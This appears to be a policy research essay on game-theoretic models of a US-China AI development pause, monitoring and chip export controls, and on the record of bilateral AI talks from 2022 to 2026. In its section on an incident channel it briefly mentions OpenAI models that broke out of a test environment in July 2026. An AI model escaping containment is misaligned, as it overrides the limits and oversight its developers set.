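None of these models includes an agreement that one side might secretly break. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such an agreement and focuses on the response window, the time a state has to react after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. In the model, two countries agree to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind the leader. Each country can comply or secretly continue development.

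Gan values each outcome as follows:

value = chance of avoiding catastrophe × (value of surviving + share of control × value of control) − costs

Surviving is worth 1, and full control over what comes afterwards is worth 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks away and the other does not respond, in which case the first takes full control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The table shows a country's resulting payoff.

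| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | C = 0.9 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5 | S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| The country advances | T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 | R = 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.8 = 1.0 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gets a higher payoff by advancing, whatever its rival does. Without monitoring, both advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if neither did.

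Monitoring changes the calculation. If inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own and both are back in the race, worth 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Let p be the chance that they find it in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32 per cent. Findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). It reaches 32 per cent when m × w = 0.383. With a window of 12 months, inspectors need a rate of about 0.032 findings per month, which means that on average they would take 31 months to find a secret programme.

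That is a surprisingly low standard, and a nervous government might not accept it. At this level of monitoring, 68 per cent of breaches would succeed, and the agreement holds only because each side weighs the odds rationally and decides not to try. To keep the success rate below 10 per cent, the countries would need six times as much monitoring.

They would not pay for it. An agreement is worth 2.5 to each country and a race 1.0, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each unit of m:

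most either side will pay for: 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings per month

Deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383 ÷ w, and consent requires it to be at most 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window, w, is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

The follower's window depends on how fast it could catch up with a leader that has stopped. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. The follower therefore takes 12 months to close a six-month lead.

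But the agreement stops only the development of more capable AI, and both countries keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that begins a year into the pause therefore starts from the same capability as one that begins when the pause does, but with twice the research speed.

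| Months into the pause | Follower's window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, although the visible gap between the countries' AI models has not changed. After that, enough monitoring to deter a breach would leave each country with a payoff below the 1.0 it gets from racing, so neither would agree to continue.

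How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, it can last until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a breach to succeed. At double the cost, it cannot begin. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement can last only until month 10.9. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement can last until month 25.5. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, which would fail in its second year on Gan's baseline numbers.

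As a country's stock of compute grows, a secret programme can do research faster. If a cap on chips froze each country's stock for the length of the pause, a secret programme would be no faster in the third year than in the first. A treaty that limited both hardware and training would require inspectors to count chips as well as watch training runs, but it would give them far more time to find a breach.

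### What chip controls change

The response window is the best argument for chip controls in the formal models. Gan tests three ways to slow the follower. Two of them, slower growth in the follower's research capacity and slower research of its own, represent restrictions on hardware. The third, slower diffusion, represents better protection of the leader's methods. The last column of the table gives the chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses alone for as long as it can without losing its lead. In an all-out race, the chance is 80 per cent.

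| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 | 24% |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 18% |

Hardware restrictions lengthen catch-up time, but they require large cuts in compute. Because research speed grows with the square root of compute, reducing speed by 25 per cent requires reducing research compute by 44 per cent (0.75 squared is about 0.56). That adds a month and a half to catch-up time. Halving diffusion adds nearly twice as much, which supports the view that distillation and the theft of methods deserve as much attention as chips. Gan does not estimate what any of these measures would cost, or whether a government could carry them out.

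If the 44 per cent hardware cut lasts through the pause, the agreement can hold until about month 24 instead of month 18.9. Compute that doubles every six months takes five months to make up the loss, so the follower's window shrinks along the same path but five months later.

If the two countries had equal compute, however, there would be no agreement to prolong. Gan considers a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind and advances only through its own research. It catches up in 4.4 months, well short of the critical window. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither side would pay for that at the baseline cost. At half the cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, so an agreement could at least begin.

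For a follower that gets nothing from diffusion, the catch-up time at the start of a pause is

17.3 × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−lag ÷ 17.3)) ÷ relative research capacity]

where the lag is in months and relative research capacity is the square root of the follower's share of the leader's compute. With China's lag of seven months and about a seventh of America's compute, the window is 10.9 months, long enough for an agreement to last until about month 10. With the same lag but half of America's compute, China's window would be 6.7 months, slightly too short for an agreement to start. Diffusion would shorten both windows, and a lag in today's models may not correspond to a lag in the far more capable ones that Gan has in mind. The comparison still suggests that China's shortage of chips, whatever caused it, is a large part of what would make an agreement enforceable.

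If the follower keeps its speed and its six-month lag but does more of the research itself, its window shrinks, because a country that depends less on copying slows down less when there is nothing new to copy. When diffusion's share of its progress falls from 81 to 41 per cent, it catches up in 7.6 months instead of 12, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. If the controls make China more self-reliant in research methods as well as chips, they could cancel much of the time gained from the chip shortage.

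The follower also has to want the agreement. In the main example each country expects half of the control if the agreement fails and they race. Suppose that the leader expects 55 per cent. The follower's share of 45 per cent applies both under the agreement and in a race, so its two payoffs become

agreement: 0.9 × (1 + 0.45 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.32
race: 0.6 × (1 + 0.45 × 4) − 0.8 = 0.88

Its gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.44, while a successful breach is still worth 3.2, so a breach is more tempting and monitoring is harder to justify. The critical window rises to 8.94 months, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. If the leader expects 60 per cent, the agreement ends at month 2.9.

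Chip controls probably have both effects, since a country with less compute takes longer to catch up and is more likely to lose a race. Gan notes that the two effects would work in opposite directions but does not combine them. With the same formulas, a hardware cut that slows the follower's research by 25 per cent and raises the leader's expected share to 55 per cent gives an end date of about month 16, three months earlier than with no control. If the leader's share rises only to 53 per cent, the two effects roughly cancel. Whether controls make the end date earlier or later therefore depends on a few percentage points in what Chinese and American leaders privately expect from a race, which nobody can measure.

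In Gan's model, a domestic ceiling on the monthly risk that a country's developers may run lowers the chance that they cause a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent if no rival exists. But if a follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global chance from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader mainly towards the end, when models are most capable, and the follower then catches up at the most dangerous stage. Reserving a quarter of compute for safety research throughout, with only 5 per cent for making models more capable, lowers the global chance to 41 per cent. Existing training-compute thresholds do not cap the speed of development, so the finding about ceilings applies to the stricter rules that some people want to build on them.

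### When danger produces restraint

Gan's agreement needs inspectors because a party would gain by breaking away. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when rivals might hold back without an agreement. In its model, two profit-maximising firms each choose how fast to develop their AI, from not at all to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g between those extremes. Once the more capable AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

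The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race. There are two cut-offs:

lower: (1 − g) × (α − β)
upper: (1 − g) × α

Below the lower cut-off, both firms race. Between the two cut-offs, racing and restraint are both equilibria. Above the upper cut-off, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can instead keep pace with safety knowledge. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety knowledge advancing at half of full speed, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advances at 90 per cent of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms lose less by holding back.

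In the middle range, firms can be stuck in a race that neither wants. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5 per cent of its expected profit, so it doesn't slow down. Both firms would gain if they slowed down together.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm learns of its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, the rival can race unobserved and build a lead that lasts after the first firm finds out. At high hazard, restraint survives any delay because neither firm wants to race ahead, even unobserved. In the middle range of hazard, it survives only if the delay is short enough, and at low hazard it fails however short the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay. Chip controls would lengthen it if they led Chinese or American laboratories to hide their best models.

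Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China, but they don't show it. A government can order two domestic firms to admit the same evaluator, but no authority can give that order to two governments. A state may also accept a risk to its economy to avoid domination by a rival, a danger that no firm in the model has to consider.

The two models also differ on how extreme danger affects cooperation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, high risk makes restraint easy. In Gan's, if a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe rather than the mild risks of the main example, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by restarting, which would make catastrophe even more likely. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it until about six months of safety research have made a race survivable. The agreement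 can therefore hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance is 28 per cent, the countries have little to gain from cooperating, and the agreement ends almost at once. The results differ because the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends only on the most advanced AI, so a firm that races alone runs the same risk as if both raced, whereas in Gan's a second racer adds to the danger.

The prisoner's dilemma could disappear if leaders believed the danger was high enough. In Gan's main example, a country that advances alone faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If its leaders put that chance above 34 per cent, breaking away would be worth less than 2.5 and they would comply without any threat. The two sides would then face an assurance problem, in which each holds back as long as it believes the other will. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, 2026) uses a game between two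 states to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, depending on the capability gap, the winner's advantage and the harm from uncontrolled AI. On this view, measuring the risks together might do more to help countries reach an agreement than another month of lead would.

### Threats in place of inspections

States might also restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state sees a rival trying to gain dominance through AI, it disrupts the project, first through covert action or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. Because every state expects this, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position, and propose keeping it stable through clearly communicated steps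 of escalation, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what is happening inside.

The strategy needs no treaty and very little trust. It would also change the purpose of chip controls. Hendrycks and colleagues place them under nonproliferation, which is aimed at rogue actors, and rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain superpowers.

Sabotage works only against projects that a rival can find and reach. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider both conditions likely to hold while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. They add that security at the main projects must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough to let rival states monitor the projects and interfere with them. They rate the risk of war under a regime that relies on sabotage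 as high. Controls that push a rival to use smuggled chips and scattered rented clusters would make its projects harder to find, though they might also keep those projects smaller.

In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer mutual deterrence to a race because it slows both sides, but they doubt that it would last. Better surveillance and computer security could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving states with only the far more dangerous threat of missile strikes. In this argument, as in Gan's clock, technical progress gradually weakens the means of enforcement.

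*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a related problem, the fear of what a leader will do with its advantage, as a signalling game. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI and can first signal that it would not use the advantage against its rival's sovereignty. The rival observes the signal and decides whether to start a preventive conflict. In games of this kind, a signal is convincing only if a state with bad intentions would lose too much by sending it. Denying a rival chips is therefore unconvincing, because an aggressive leader and a merely cautious one would both do it. Letting the rival buy chips or inspect data centres would be more informative because the leader gives something up.

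### Export controls as a move in the game

All the models so far treat a chip shortage as a fixed condition. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* (2024) comes closer to modelling the controls themselves. It uses Stackelberg games, in which the United States first chooses how strict its export controls will be, on a continuous scale, and China then responds. The article examines how Washington can use its lead in semiconductors to force difficult trade-offs on China. Because it models a contest over technological leadership, it does not show whether stricter controls make a safety agreement more or less likely.

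*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a bargain that is roughly the opposite of an export control. The leader shares some of its technical discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The bargain needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. When the rewards of supremacy are high, it avoids a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. An export control could therefore move rivals into or out of the range where a bargain is possible.

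Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine the effect of the resources available to firms in a race. More resources per firm always bring advanced AI sooner, but they can make it either more or less dangerous when it arrives, depending on the size of the market. Although the players are again firms, the result counts against the assumption that fewer chips must make developers more careful, since scarcity slows development but may also lead a developer to cut back on safety.

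No published model appears to cover the full sequence in which a leader sets a control, a follower responds by building its own chips, and the two then negotiate an agreement that could change the control. Gan's formulas give some indication of how that negotiation might go. When the follower expects only 45 per cent of control, its agreement ends at month 10.8. If compliance also gave it access to chips that it valued at 0.12, about a twentieth of what the agreement is worth to it, the end date would return to roughly month 19. This supports Belfield's idea of offering chips as a reward for joining a safety agreement. But the chips would also add to the follower's compute. If they raised it by half, the agreement would again end earlier, by about three and a half months, so the reward would have to be something other than training hardware, or chips that the seller could switch off after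 a breach.

### Simulation games

Games with human players can include things that equations leave out, such as anger, misunderstanding and bureaucratic delay. In Intelligence Rising, a game about AI, players represent four or more governments and technology companies, including the United States, China, Google and Tencent, in race-like conditions. It began as unstructured role-play in early 2019. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the game's facilitators draw lessons from four years of running it, looking for recurring storylines and strategies.

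Wargames can reveal possibilities that a modeller would miss, but they are weak evidence about chip controls. The facilitators report what struck them rather than the results of a controlled comparison, and players who are told that the game is about a race will expect one. A better test would have many groups play the same scenario, half of them with an export control already in force, and compare how often each half reached an agreement. It would cost little compared with most research on this question.

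### What the numbers leave out

Gan says that the national values are illustrative, and there is no evidence on how much a government values survival or control. The figures for catastrophe and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Month 18.9 therefore should not be read as a forecast. The finding that the window shrinks while compute grows is much more robust, because it does not depend on the payoffs.

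The model also assumes that a breach is decisive, so the follower has won once it passes the leader's frozen frontier. In Gan's calibration, however, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would fall behind and still finish first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower's breach is not decisive and there is little to deter. The assumption is reasonable if a temporary lead lets a country disable its rival's weapons or data centres.

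Gan's model counts money and staff as monitoring costs, but not the risk from what inspectors might learn. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can endanger a country. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn where the centre is vulnerable. In the baseline example, the unit cost of monitoring is assumed to be 27, and no agreement can start if it exceeds 47. If governments counted the security risk as equivalent to three-quarters of the financial cost, the total would pass 47 and the agreement would fail on the first day. Monitoring tools that reveal less could therefore matter as much as cheaper ones.

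Trust is also missing, although the model could include it. Gan shows that racing remains an equilibrium even when an agreement is possible, so each side's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. If the countries buy the most monitoring that either would pay for, then with Gan's payoffs, at the start of the pause, the follower does better by complying only if it thinks the leader is at least 36 per cent likely to comply. This threshold rises to 60 per cent at month 12 and 92 per cent at month 18. With the least monitoring that deters a breach, the follower would have to be certain that the leader would comply.

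Resentment of chip controls could make China less confident that the United States would comply with an agreement. A Chinese government that saw the controls as proof of American intentions might put the chance of American compliance at 30 per cent, and would then refuse an agreement that the payoffs alone would support. At 70 per cent it would accept, but would want to leave soon after the first year. The controls may therefore lengthen the response window while lowering the confidence that both sides need to use it. The models can quantify the first effect, but evidence on the second has to come from how the two governments have behaved in actual talks.

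## The diplomatic record: AI talks before and after changes in chip rules

If chip controls destroy trust, as the Cairo Review essay argues, Beijing should be less willing to talk about AI after each new restriction. If controls give Washington bargaining power, Beijing should at some point have offered safety measures in exchange for looser controls. Since October 2022, the United States has changed what China may buy or rent often enough that we can roughly check both predictions.

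### October 2022: no talks to break off

When the first broad controls appeared on 7 October 2022, the United States and China had no official talks on AI safety, so the controls could not end any. Relations were already bad. In August, China had suspended climate talks and cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

Beijing protested against the chip rules and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. But Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali five weeks after the rules came out. In February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a non-binding call for the responsible military use of AI at a conference in The Hague.

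That same month an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon. The US Secretary of State postponed a trip to Beijing, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In May, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron, and in July it announced export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. A year passed without government talks on AI. The chip rules may have contributed, but the balloon incident and tensions over Taiwan would probably have been enough to prevent talks.

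### From Bletchley to Geneva

The events that followed the next round of controls do not fit the trust hypothesis well. On 17 October 2023 BIS closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800, and three days later China announced that exports of graphite, which battery makers need, would require permits. Yet on 1 November a Chinese vice-minister attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the European Union in a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On 15 November Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed to hold government talks on AI.

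The Bletchley Declaration committed China to very little. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies on plans to test new models before release. This was closer to real safety work, but China took no part because Britain had not invited it to that session. In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly, the American one in March and the Chinese one in July.

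The talks promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls. In the meeting they raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

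In Geneva, Washington wanted a technical discussion of risk that excluded chip controls, whereas Beijing considered the controls part of the subject. The approaching US election also gave Chinese officials a reason to wait. The meeting therefore supports a weaker version of the trust hypothesis, in which officials still meet despite chip controls but spend much of the meeting discussing them. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) describes Geneva as an exchange about technological risks and global governance, and doesn't mention the complaint.

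### The statement on nuclear weapons

The most specific commitment of the Biden years came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, and in May an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

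The statement has no means of verification. It covers only the decision to launch, so either country could still use AI in early warning or in choosing targets, where a mistake could mislead the person who decides. Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, so neither had to give up much to agree. Still, the two governments agreed on a principle about a grave risk while all the chip controls were in force.

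On 2 December, just over two weeks later, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China and blacklisted about 140 companies. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Neither government withdrew from the nuclear statement, but they had not set up any regular meetings that the new rules could have interrupted.

### What the loosening bought

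American interest in safety diplomacy fell after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. At the Paris AI summit in February, China signed the final declaration and the United States refused. Chinese resentment of chip rules therefore cannot be the only reason for the lack of cooperation.

In April 2025 the US government required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then dropped its objection in July. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the reversal to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which are used in cars, motors and weapons and are mostly made in China. Later in July, China's premier proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, but the Trump administration showed no interest in joining. The two governments held no AI safety talks in the rest of 2025.

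An even clearer exchange of concessions followed in the autumn. On 29 September BIS extended its blacklists to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones. China responded on 9 October with sweeping export controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur, and the two presidents met in South Korea at the end of the month. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to effectively remove its rare earth controls and to end its retaliation against American chipmakers. The United States suspended the ownership rule until 10 November 2026, according to China Daily.

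Beijing thus won relief from an American export control by threatening supplies that American factories needed. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that retaliation works faster than a safety concession, especially since Washington had not asked for such a concession.

The H200 decision of December 2025 went further than the H20 one, and Beijing made little use of it. In *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), Stan reports that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each:

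10 × 75,000 = 750,000 chips

An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, so the offer of three-quarters of a million H200s exceeded Epoch AI's central estimate of all the AI computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which was 660,000 H100-equivalents. By July 2026 very few had shipped, according to an American trade official, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. A government that turns these chips away is unlikely to accept limits on its own AI programme in exchange for them.

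### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. AI safety was on the agenda. According to Stan, the leaders discussed working together on shared safety standards but signed nothing, and the US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up. China's Foreign Ministry, quoted by China Daily, went further and said the two presidents had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue about AI.

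Both accounts can be true, since leaders can agree to talk without signing anything. The American claim about chips is more surprising, because China often complains about the controls. The trade representative may have meant only that the two sides did not negotiate over them.

The summit also dealt with much larger matters than AI. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The two sides meant different things by this, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Trump wanted China to open its market to American business, while Xi wanted a predictable relationship in which Washington would not obstruct China's rise. Chip controls are designed to obstruct that rise, so the phrase left a disagreement between the leaders unsettled. The Federal's *White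 House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* notes that the American fact sheet left out Taiwan, which reportedly featured prominently in the private talks.

### Washington, September 2026

The first session of the promised dialogue took place in New York in the week of 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead those negotiations, also led the AI session. It went ahead even though two weeks earlier American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

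Putting AI into the trade talks has advantages. Bessent and He are senior, know each other, and already have a reason to keep meeting, whereas the mid-level officials in Geneva had no such routine. But a tariff dispute can now delay a discussion of biological weapons, and finance officials are not the best people to judge whether an AI model can help make them.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. On 24 September he said that AI should remain "always under human control", while Trump wrote online that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took Trump's post as a sign that he would stand by his opposition to guardrails. It described the exchange as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

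At their summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for their governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met. The governments published separate statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The commitments match almost word for word, but the White House promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese State Council promised it "in" November. The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports an American claim that the leaders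 had agreed on this term, but the Chinese text still used "AI".

China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), mentions neither chips nor Taiwan, and these omissions matter more than the terminology. The list covers tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, cooperation against narcotics and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which means they had not yet signed it.

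### The incident channel

An incident channel would move the two countries from talks to exchanging information, the second of the four steps of cooperation. Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

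The hardest detail to settle is how serious an incident must be to require a warning. For example, would Beijing have had to tell Washington if the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 had belonged to a Chinese laboratory? Requiring governments to report every unauthorised action by a model would produce more messages than anyone could read, but if they had to report only incidents that threatened the other country, the government with the strongest motive to keep quiet would decide which ones qualified. A warning also reveals what a country's models can do, and sometimes how its laboratories protect them.

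Even a well-designed hotline is useless if nobody answers it, as the Pentagon found after the balloon incident. Regular use in quiet times would help, because officials would get to know one another and learn what a normal message looks like. Chip controls make such use harder in at least one way. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model running on chips that it had smuggled or rented without a licence, a warning could give American prosecutors evidence, unless the two governments had agreed not to use reports for enforcement. No published text contains such a promise.

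### The rule and the summit in November

After the Washington summit, China said it was willing to keep up the dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Soon afterwards, on 20 October, its Commerce Ministry objected to an American order that civilian federal agencies stop using Chinese AI (China Economic Net, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). On 12 November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and American politicians renewed their calls for tighter controls.

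BIS then published the rule on remote access a few days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials prepared for a Chinese response and that the administration was divided over how to regulate overseas chip sales.

China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry both responded on 17 November. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two sides (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Both statements were careful, and neither mentioned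 the AI dialogue.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

The Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported on 20 November that Trump said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures for AI. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes his phrase, "joint guardrails", and adds that he gave no details. Yet on the day of the meeting he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together (EconoTimes'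 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump's two statements are consistent if he wants a private arrangement with China and no rules for anyone else, but he has not said whether he does.

Bessent was more specific. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. As he describes it, this would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, since it covers every kind of weapon. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since a soldier who approves a machine's list of targets in seconds is still involved. The agreement also appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). The evidence for it is Bessent's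 account on television, whereas both governments put their 2024 commitment in writing.

| | In both governments' written accounts | Only said, or in one side's account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | That the talks took place | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | "Strategic stability" | Agreement on an AI dialogue (China); chips not discussed (United States) |
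| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue; incident channel | Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" (United States) |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No specific AI commitment | "Joint guardrails" and humans in military decisions (United States) |

The dialogue was due to meet again in November. Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar, wrote on 13 November that technical discussions would take place before the leaders met (*Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026)). On 24 November, a caption in a column by Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as set for that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of a session by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or the session may have been delayed.

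There is also no sign so far that China has carried out its threatened countermeasures. In the past, it restricted graphite three days after the October 2023 rules and banned metal exports the day after the December 2024 rules, but took seven months to act against Micron. This time it has good reasons to wait, because companies can comment on the American rule until 19 January, the trade truce runs until 10 January, and Ng reports that the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

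### Counting the cases

The table lists the main changes in what China could buy or rent, and whether the two governments agreed to new AI talks within six months of each one. The September 2025 ownership rule covered many goods besides chips.

| Change | Direction | Beijing's response | New AI talks agreed within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first controls | Tighter | WTO complaint; later Micron and metals | No |
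| October 2023: A800 and H800 | Tighter | Graphite permits | Yes, in November 2023 |
| December 2024: memory | Tighter | Ban on metal exports | No |
| April 2025: H20 | Tighter | Protest, during a tariff war | No |
| July 2025: H20 | Looser | Discouraged purchases | No |
| September 2025: ownership rule | Tighter | Rare-earth controls | No |
| December 2025: H200 | Looser | Held up imports | Yes, in May 2026 |
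| November 2026: remote access | Tighter | Threat of countermeasures | Too early to tell |

Leaving out the last case, talks followed one of five tightenings and one of two loosenings. That looks like a small point for the trust hypothesis, but chance would produce it easily. If two of the seven cases had to be followed by talks and the chip rules made no difference, there would be 21 equally likely ways to choose the two, and 10 of them would fall entirely among the tightenings:

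chance that at least one loosening is followed by talks = 1 − 10/21 ≈ 52%

A pattern that would arise by chance half the time is very weak evidence. The count also depends on the six-month limit and on giving very different rules equal weight.

Tighter chip controls don't always block talks. China signed the Bletchley Declaration and agreed to government talks within a month of a major tightening, and Xi received Trump on the day another took effect. Loosening controls doesn't reliably produce talks either. The H20 reversal led to none, and the leaders took five months after the H200 decision to agree on a dialogue. By the American account, they did so without discussing chips.

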